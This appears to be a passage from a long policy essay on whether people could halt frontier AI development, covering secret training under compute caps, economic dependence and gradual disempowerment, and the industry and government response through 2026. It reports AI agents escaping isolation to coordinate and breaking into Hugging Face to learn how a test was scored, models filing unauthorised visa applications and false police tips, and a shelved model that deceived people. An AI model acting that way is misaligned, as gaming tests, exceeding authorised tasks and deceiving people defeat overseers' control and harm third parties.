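Sixteen H100s running for a year at half their top speed complete about 5 × 10^23 operations. That is the most anyone could do at a site just within the cap, where there would be no inspector. The run would be illegal without approval, but the coalition might not notice it. The next table shows how long it would be before such a run could train a model that takes 10^26 or 10^28 operations with today's methods.

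| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 10^26 today | 10^28 today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 13 years | 24 years |
| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 9 years |
| 10-fold | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 20-fold | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |

Faster chips would not change these figures, because the cap counts a chip twice as fast as an H100 as two H100s. But a larger secret site, with 1,600 H100s, would shorten all the times in the threefold row by about four years, so a model that takes 10^26 operations today would be within reach in less than a year.

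The lower rates are more plausible in the right-hand column, because followers cannot copy the dangerous capability from a leader's answers if nobody has reached it yet. The 1.5-fold row assumes that the treaty's restrictions on research work fairly well. A halt might last for decades with those restrictions, but perhaps for less than five years without them. This is also a reason to halt early, since a coalition that waited until someone had built the 10^28 model would face the left-hand column's shorter times, or worse.

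A limit on a model's ability would not become less effective in this way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which stays meaningful even if developers need less compute to reach it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers loss much better than compute alone for this reason. But Kaplan (2026), in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that companies waiting at such a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. And a secret project would not report its loss, so the coalition would still have to find the project's chips.

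These times all apply to people who cheat in secret. A government that withdrew openly could move much faster, because the draft treaty lets countries keep their data centres so people can keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. After that, a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries time to react, but everyone would lose much of the AI they already use.

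## The case that economic dependence removes the choice

Dismantling AI chips would take away services that people already use, and the more people relied on those services, the more harm it would do. Some people think societies will eventually rely on AI so heavily that they will decide not to halt it because the harm would be too great, even if every rival would stop too and any secret project would be detected.

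### Butler's "Book of the Machines"

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, made this argument in "Darwin among the Machines", an article that a Christchurch newspaper printed in June 1863. He urged people to destroy every machine immediately. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, it would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". According to his preface to *Erewhon*, his novel about a country that destroys its machines, the article was the first part of the book he wrote.

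In the novel, an imaginary treatise called the "Book of the Machines" argues that people adopt machines because each one is profitable. A manufacturer who refuses the latest machine loses business to those who use it, so people keep improving machines for their own profit, and the change is too gradual for anyone to object at a particular point. Eventually, people cannot live without machines. The treatise estimates that if people lost all their machines, even knives and clothes, along with the knowledge of how to make more, humanity would die out in six weeks.

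The Erewhonians ban further inventions anyway and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a limit they settle on after years of argument. This follows a civil war that is said to have killed half of them. A novel isn't evidence of what real people would accept, but Butler's plot shows the difference between two claims that are easy to confuse: that stopping would be ruinous and that nobody would do it.

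Another Erewhonian replies that machines are only extra limbs. People depend completely on their hands, but nobody thinks their hands rule them. This is a good reply as long as people decide what the machines do.

### Gradual disempowerment

Butler's machines still need people to build and tend them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if AI systems could do without people, and argue that humanity could lose control permanently even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

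1. Economies mostly serve people because they need people. Firms pay workers, who spend their wages, so firms make what workers want. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it.
2. States need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives citizens some influence even where they cannot vote, because they can strike, rebel or refuse orders.
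3. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in nearly all these roles. Firms and states that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't.
4. As wages shrink, firms have less reason to make what workers want. As governments come to live on taxes from AI profits, they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them.
5. Companies that profit from automation use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which brings more automation and more profit.
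6. By the time people want to reverse the process, they have lost most of the influence they would need to do so.

To support the fourth step, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, since it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But most Norwegians still had jobs and paid taxes, which would no longer be true if AI did nearly all the work.

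Redistribution would not fully solve the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would have to go hungry, but people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues can fairly assume this, because they want to know where such progress leads. But it would be circular to use their scenario to show that people cannot interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues themselves believe that people can still intervene, though they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

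### Who would pay for a halt and who could block it

People can depend on AI in at least four ways, and a halt would hurt a different group in each:

| What people depend on | Who would pay for a halt | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| High share prices and loans to AI companies | Shareholders, including people saving for a pension, and lenders | AI companies and their investors, by lobbying and funding candidates |
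| Economic growth and tax revenue | Taxpayers, and countries that export chips | The governments that would have to order the halt |
| AI tools in daily use | Firms and workers, if the halt covered existing models | Employers and voters |
| AI in place of human skills | Anyone who needs work that few people can still do | Nobody would have to, because too few people could take over from the AI |

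Investors would be the first to lose money from a halt in AI development. American shares are worth more than $75 trillion, about two and a half times what the country produces in a year, according to New York Times figures in Harvard GSAS's *How AI Might Impact the Economy*. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Jason Furman, 2026) attributes about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT's launch in 2022 to seven companies. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Part of that value comes from profits investors expect from models that haven't been built yet, so a halt would reduce it even if every existing model kept running.

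Lenders are also becoming involved. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that American data centres and their power supply will require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the railways took. Five of the biggest technology companies will probably invest more than $800 billion in 2026, up from $97 billion in 2020, and for the first time this exceeds the cash their operations bring in. They and their suppliers borrow much of the rest. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November financial stability report, puts borrowing for advanced computing at over $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31 per cent of bonds from financially sound companies outside finance, up from less than 6 per cent. Chip designers often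 guarantee part of the value of the chips that secure their customers' loans, and may own shares in those customers, so one company's failure could hurt several others.

These figures measure how much investors could lose from a halt, which gives them a reason to fight one. The American elections of 2026 offer some evidence on whether they would win. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections, put $50.7 million into the primaries. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Bores lost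 to someone who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The industry then avoided most close races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes one exception, in which groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. That night, voters around the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

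If AI money gave the industry a veto, the industry should have done better in these votes. But none of them was about halting AI development, and Leading the Future's money may influence officials more than it influences voters. People can also vote against a data centre near their homes without wanting AI development to stop.

### How much of the economy rests on AI

Many people believe that the American economy would be shrinking without data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that "we'd basically be in a recession right now" without them. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a calculation by Furman that seems to support this, but Furman warned that it did not show what would have happened without the spending. The calculation only subtracts spending on data centres and information technology from total growth. It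 does not account for the fact that much of the equipment comes from abroad, or that other investment might have taken the place of this spending.

In November 2026 Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much the AI boom had added to GDP. By the third quarter of that year, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that paid for imports. The boom also pushed up interest rates, which discouraged building in areas such as housing. In the model, the construction boom raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. The total rises to 0.6 per cent when the model includes the stock boom, which makes shareholders richer and leads them to spend more.

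If the construction boom ended and AI stocks lost their gains, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That is a loss of roughly $250 billion a year in an economy of about $34 trillion, far short of a recession. Furman stresses that this is only one model and considers whether a crash would be so mild.

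The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* gives a higher estimate, putting the combined boost at over a percentage point a year. Furman's 0.6 per cent built up over about two years, or roughly 0.3 points a year. The International Monetary Fund has described a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI, leaving world output 1.1 per cent lower by 2028 and American output 1.8 per cent lower, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). For comparison, American output fell by about 4 per cent in the recession of 2007–09. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) notes that the scenario is not a forecast. It also differs from a halt, because investors in the scenario discover that AI is worth less than they thought, while a halt would leave them with AI that works. But a legal ban could end investment more suddenly than disappointment would.

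A halt would also be expensive for countries whose cooperation it would require. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use, and 凤凰网 reports that the country's exports in September were more than 80 per cent higher than a year earlier. Its government would have a strong reason to resist limits on sales.

These estimates all leave out the benefits of future AI. Amodei thinks that powerful AI could make economies grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. If it did, a country that waited a year and grew by 2 per cent instead of 10 would end that year about 7 per cent poorer than it could have been, about ten times the loss in Furman's simulation. For anyone who shares Amodei's hopes, this is the main cost of a halt. But people do not depend on income they have never had, and they are more likely to fight for a job or a pension they already have.

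Governments may be an exception, since they plan around future growth. Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) is about whether AI could repair America's public finances. A government that had borrowed on the assumption that AI would repair its finances could find halting AI very hard to afford.

Amodei argued in January 2026 that data centres were already tying the financial interests of technology companies to the political interests of the American government, which could produce "perverse incentives". He saw signs of this in the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's opposition to regulating AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he also worried that democracy depends on the economy needing ordinary people. If Furman is right, data centres contribute less to growth than Amodei supposed. But officials who believe that only data centres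 are preventing a recession will protect them whether or not that is true, so a better estimate could make a halt a little easier.

### Daily use and lost skills

As of mid-2026, most American firms depended on AI much less than the investment figures might suggest, and could have lost their AI tools without much trouble. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff whose analysis mostly dates from June 2026, found that most firms were not using AI very intensively, or at all, although use was growing rapidly. The effects on jobs and productivity still looked small. These findings are averages, and a software company whose programmers had stopped writing code by hand would depend on AI much more.

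Dependence can also begin before people use AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing abilities they expect AI to take over. A student who thinks AI will soon translate better than any person has little reason to study translation, and a law firm that expects to automate junior work has little reason to train juniors. The skills then become scarce, which makes AI more necessary, perhaps before it can do the work well.

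Dependence is hardest to reverse when people have lost the skills that AI replaced. A government could compensate investors within months, but it would need years to train new translators and longer to replace experienced surgeons. Butler's treatise-writer seems to have seen this, since his prediction of extinction within six weeks assumes that people have lost their knowledge as well as their machines. But lost skills are an obstacle to a halt only if it switches off the AI that replaced them.

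### A product its users would pay to be rid of

People who use something every day may still wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using real payments to American college students. They first measured how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while others kept theirs. On average, users wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram.

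The researchers then offered a different choice, in which the other students at the university would deactivate their accounts as well. Users were now willing to pay, on average, $28 to have everyone off TikTok for a month, themselves included, and $10 to have everyone off Instagram. They had wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok alone, because they would miss out on what their friends were doing.

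The usual measure of a product's value counts only the first answer, and by that measure both platforms made students better off. When Bursztyn and colleagues also counted the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use, they found that both platforms made students worse off. They call this a product market trap, in which active users would prefer the platform not to exist.

The experiment suggests that heavy use of AI would not prove that people oppose a halt. Students who wanted $59 to leave TikTok looked dependent on it, yet many of them would have welcomed a ban. The experiment also puts a dollar figure on the pressure to keep up with others, much as the potatoes a Māori tribe traded for a musket measured the pressure from neighbours who were arming.

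No published experiment seems to have asked the same questions about AI. Researchers could easily ask office workers what payment they would accept to give up AI for a month while their colleagues kept it, and how much they would pay for the whole office to give it up. The answers could differ from those about TikTok, since AI is probably a trap only in some uses. An AI that explains a medical diagnosis is useful even if nobody else has one, but an AI that polishes job applications mainly helps an applicant beat others, so it loses most of its value once everyone uses it.

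Even a clear result would be only indirectly relevant to a halt, because it would show whether people want to use today's AI. They could be glad to have today's models but want no stronger ones, or the reverse.

### Keeping the models already in use

A weakness of the argument from dependence is that people could stop developing stronger models and still use the ones they have. Translators, programmers and hospitals would keep their current tools, which would probably become cheaper as chips and software improved. AI companies would also save the cost of training new models.

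Greater use of AI does not by itself weaken this reply. A halt in 2030 would let people keep the AI they relied on by then, so growing dependence makes it harder to give up existing AI but not necessarily harder to stop developing more advanced AI.

Butler's treatise-writer gave nearly the same reply. "I fear none of the existing machines," he wrote. He feared how fast they were turning into something else. He still wanted to destroy the most advanced ones, even though they were harmless, because he thought people could not stop the progress otherwise. When researchers drafted the treaty on superintelligence, they considered dismantling chips for a similar reason. If inspectors cannot tell running a model from training one, a halt may require taking away some of the AI that people already have. The distinction also blurs if the models in use can do AI research.

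The reply is weakest for investors, who have paid for growth that a halt would prevent. Some AI companies might be unable to repay their loans from what existing models earn. Their customers could still keep the service, since other firms could buy the data centres cheaply, as they bought fibre-optic networks after the telecoms crash of 2001. Governments could also pay investors to accept a halt, if they were willing to spend enough. Britain ended a very profitable business this way in 1833, when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies. It agreed to pay £20 million, about 40 per cent of its annual spending, to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

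Existing models might also stop being good enough. A bank that uses AI to find flaws in its software needs a model about as good as the one its attackers have. If a secret project or a country outside the agreement kept improving its models, the bank would become less safe each year, and its managers would press for the halt to end. If everyone observed the halt, attackers would not get better models, although they could still find new ways to use old ones.

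The reply fails completely if the dangerous model is already in use. If people discovered that a system was deceiving them only after it had spread through hospitals, banks and armies, stopping its successor would not be enough. They would have to withdraw the system itself and face all the disruption of doing without it, including a shortage of people who could take over its work.

Governments could prepare for this by requiring essential services to practise running without AI, much as hospitals keep generators for power cuts. But the practice would cost money every year, and a hospital that kept enough trained staff for it would be more expensive to run than one that didn't.

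## What warnings have changed so far

Competition, the spread of the technology and economic dependence are all reasons to expect people to carry on with AI even when they recognise the danger. Since March 2023, researchers, employees and finally the heads of AI companies have asked for AI development to slow down or stop, and the response provides some evidence on whether that expectation is right. Hardly anyone has given up much to heed these warnings. The reasons differ from case to case, and they matter more for the comparison with conquest than how little people have given up.

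### Two appeals from outside the companies

More than 30,000 people, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, signed an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. They asked every AI developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not agree quickly. No leading company paused. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its intended rival to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company.

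The letter was not binding, and signing it required no sacrifice. Governments did take up the subject that year. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations to the American government, a small but binding requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

Some binding laws have lasted longer. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both can fine companies that don't comply, but neither law limits how fast a company can build its next model.

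In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with its Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 100,000 people eventually signed. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. No government adopted such a prohibition. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) presented his effort as the extreme alternative to whatever the industry might accept.

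### A break-in and a change of tone

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

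In late July, before METR had reported, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) pointed out the same day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, which required nothing of either company.

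The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed it because it helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Schmid thinks bystanders need something close to this before they can fail or succeed together. After signing, no signatory could plausibly think they were alone in worrying.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Dario Amodei published his call to slow down. Amodei proposed three steps:

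1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

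Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for others. Within nine hours, Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the general direction. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry appeals for a slowdown. The first step requires a company to give up some privacy but doesn't slow it down. The other two would slow companies down, and nobody can take them alone.

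### The White House accord

President Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. But on 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Companies that sign are supposed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and have a committee of independent directors make sure faults are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed and told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

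The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies can meet all of their own deadlines without delaying the training of any model.

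The White House was firmer about incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. Officials replied that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company, though they named no penalty, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Still, the government had relied on voluntary arrangements, and it began giving orders within two weeks of signing one, after embarrassing incidents that did little harm.

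### What the companies gave up

OpenAI made the clearest sacrifice of the autumn when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI lost a product launch amid intense competition, but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

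*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, six weeks is worth about 1.6 points. The pretraining delay is more interesting than a delayed release, because a company can still use a finished model in its own research while withholding it from the public, whereas delaying training postpones the model itself.

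Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision may have cost OpenAI money, but Basu mentions a report that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. On the day of the accord, the company launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The New York Times reported the same day that people at OpenAI had warned about safety long before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers, and that executives had dismissed the warnings.

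These delays show that a leading company can hold something back for a few weeks and survive. They provide little evidence about whether it could do so for a year, because no company has yet kept holding back while a rival moved clearly ahead.

### Promises to stop at a danger threshold

Several companies had promised in writing to do more than this. They named levels of danger in advance and undertook not to go past them without adequate safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a threshold, though each company chose its own. Three of the leading developers later revised their policies:

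| Company | What it first promised | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, to pause training if its models' dangers outran its safety measures | In February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop regardless of rivals, and kept a weaker one to delay if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant |
| OpenAI | In 2023, to stop developing any model whose risk stayed "critical" after safeguards | In April 2025 it reserved a right to adjust its requirements, on certain conditions, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
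| Google DeepMind | In 2024, that it might put a model on hold if it lacked adequate safeguards | In February 2025 it added that some of its safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones |

Companies have kept some of the milder promises. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, as its policy required, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for such models, which no longer covered some employees who might steal them. While Anthropic's models were still at a lower danger level, Amodei had told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company's commitments had so far "held up pretty well". That was fair at the time, but Anthropic later withdrew the most demanding commitment.

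Anthropic dropped the promise before keeping it had required any real sacrifice, and gave competition as a main reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors carried on would not help anyone. The company was acting on the second half of the argument from competition, that stopping alone prevents nothing.

The revisions fit a trust game better than a prisoner's dilemma, at least if the companies mean what they wrote. A company that wanted to race whatever its rivals did would have no reason to make its safeguards conditional on theirs. But OpenAI's clause, which can release it from a requirement if a rival goes ahead, does not oblige it to stop if its rivals stop. Companies with such clauses might therefore never halt together, even if they would all prefer to.

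### Congress and Beijing

A law could supply the missing obligation within one country. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier AI that members had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave states free to pass stronger laws.

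| Proposal | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Lori Trahan | Independent organisations evaluate models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Relies on outside organisations for testing |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies, and officials can limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start only after 18 months |

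The SAFE AI Act comes closest to establishing collective control over AI in the United States, since officials could issue emergency orders to halt a project almost immediately after it passed. But if Congress passed it in February 2027, most of its other measures would not start until August 2028, well after the date by which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

Any of these bills could fail for lack of political support or time. FRONTIER began in July as a bipartisan bill sponsored by a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists uniform national standards among the bill's aims. The revised version lets states go further, and Obernolte's name is not on it. SAFE has one Republican backer. Bills that do not pass by 3 January lapse with the present Congress, and their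 supporters would have to reintroduce them in the next one, which Democrats will control. Trump could veto any bill that passes, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

The talks between the United States and China have produced even less that is binding. Besides agreeing to the dialogue on superintelligence, the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes in a footnote. A hotline would help in an emergency like the one at Hugging Face, but it does not limit either country's development, so neither gives anything up by having it. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". That claim is sweeping, but no Chinese company had joined the call.

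### How Amodei changed his mind

Amodei's opinion is among the most important in this record, and it changed during 2026. In January he considered even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep developing AI. In a June essay he complained that governments' early actions were at least a year behind AI's progress, and Anthropic published a proposed law on testing frontier models. In July he signed the employees' statement, and in September he wrote that "we must slow the pace".

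His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had worked as a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was no better behaved could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

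Neither reason concerns China, which had been the centre of Amodei's case in January. No Chinese leader had offered to stop, and nobody had found a new way to enforce an agreement. In the terms of Grace's table, Amodei raised his estimate of the danger and changed nothing else. One of the most powerful people in the industry had said the world would not permit a slowdown, and eight months later his view depended largely on how frightened he was. This is good evidence that "we cannot" sometimes means "it is not yet worth it". But it is only one case, and he may have come to think that a difficult plan was better than none.

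Amodei does not regret opposing the pause proposed in 2023. He argues that the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to work out how to inspect data centres, for example, or to negotiate with China. More than three years later, he and 1,170 others signed a statement that the tools for pacing AI did not exist.

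Amodei's new position also has a gap. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he also says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. On Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. If that is roughly the real lead, Anthropic's six weeks would use up nearly half of it, and two years would be impossible without either an agreement with China or much tighter controls on chips. Amodei wants both, but he says less about what to do if he gets neither.

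In his November essay Amodei went further than in September and outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement and government power over the pace of development. But he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That is also a promise, but it depends on Anthropic's own belief, which outsiders cannot measure. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. He also objects that Anthropic gives others a reason to race by racing to the front itself to set a good example.

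Calling a halt infeasible is a different objection from calling it undesirable. Someone who thinks a halt is undesirable has little reason to find out whether it is feasible, and may accept weak arguments that it is not.

### Three readings of the record

The record so far fits three explanations: people cannot stop, they could but do not want to, or they are only beginning to. The companies' promises weakened just as the argument from competition predicts, which supports the first explanation. The employees who signed in July, who know their employers better than most of us do, also described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

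But we learn that people can't do something when they try and fail, and the people with the most power have not tried to slow or halt AI development. The American government has not ordered its companies to slow down or offered China a verifiable halt. Until someone makes such an attempt, companies' failure to stop unilaterally mainly confirms what almost everybody already believed, that no single company controls AI development.

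The second reading deserves more respect than people who fear AI usually give it. Many who oppose a slowdown doubt the danger, and they have some reason to. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt no one and did little economic damage, as Amodei concedes. The visa applications led to nothing. A sceptic can say that these are ordinary software failures, which companies found, reported and fixed, and that people have predicted catastrophe from each new model since before GPT-4.

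Others think the benefits of AI are worth some danger. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to about six million more deaths, which nobody should dismiss. But six million is about 0.07 per cent of the people now alive, so even someone who cares only about people now alive should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,400. Anyone who opposes the delay because of the lives at stake must therefore doubt that it would reduce the risk this much. That doubt can be reasonable, but few of them explain it.

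David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can afford but the makers of many small, specialised models cannot. He is right about fixed costs, but a legislature can exempt small developers, as the original FRONTIER Act did in part by varying its requirements with a company's size. Exemptions carry their own risk, because small models that anyone can download and alter may also be dangerous.

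Amodei's proposals give less support to Sacks's suspicion about motives. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would usually seek one mild national law that overrode state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei asking for nearly the opposite: states should be free to go further in most areas, and obeying the law should not shield a company from liability. His motives are still in question, because a rich company can afford to comply with fifty sets of rules more easily than a poor one can. Karpf, from the other side of politics, reached a suspicion similar to Sacks's. In September Sacks proposed a fair test by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their appeal had been a bid for regulatory capture or an election trick. Anthropic has since met the test with a six-week slowdown,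 which may be a start or only a token gesture.

If the second reading is right, the objection to the conquest analogy is partly right too. A society that could stop and chooses not to is in a different position from the Moriori, who had no say in whether anyone invaded. Americans who weigh the danger, find it small and go on building have exercised the control that the objectors describe, even if they turn out to be wrong. If they are wrong, step 3 of the objection fails, because it claims that a society in control will recognise the danger and act. But most American adults say AI is moving too fast, so "they do not want to" describes the White House much better than it describes the public.

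On the third reading, less than four years is too short to judge. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after Hiroshima. Compared with these cases, AI policy is moving fast. In 2023 those calling for restraint were mostly outsiders, and AI companies ignored them. By the end of 2026 the heads of the companies were asking for laws, one had delayed a training run, and members of Congress had drafted a power to halt dangerous projects.

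The weakness of this reading is that its supporters can repeat it every year. Negotiators on the ozone layer had thirteen years because the damage built up slowly, and they could still reverse it. If Amodei is even roughly right about the next 6 to 12 months, people could be making steady progress towards control and still arrive too late. So anyone who believes that action is beginning should be willing to name what would have to happen by the end of 2027:

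| | People cannot stop | They do not want to | They are beginning to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal law on frontier AI | Passes, if at all, with powers that officials dare not use for fear of China | Fails or meets a veto, with opponents calling the danger exaggerated | Passes with a power to halt projects, and officials start using it |
| Delays by companies | Last weeks, and end when a rival pulls ahead | End when the alarm fades, whether or not a rival is close | Grow to months, with several companies delaying together |
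| The next serious incident | Leaders ask for restraint and keep building | Leaders treat it as a fault to repair | Governments impose limits that cost companies money |
| Talks with China | Break down over how to check compliance | Stay on hotlines and military uses | Reach a first joint trial of inspections |

The table omits the accord's deadlines because we would expect the companies to meet them under all three readings. A veto would be stronger evidence for the second reading than for the first, since Congress must pass a limit before a president can veto it. More than one reading may be correct, for different people. At present the first describes a company acting alone fairly well, the second describes the White House, and the third describes Congress and perhaps a few of the companies.

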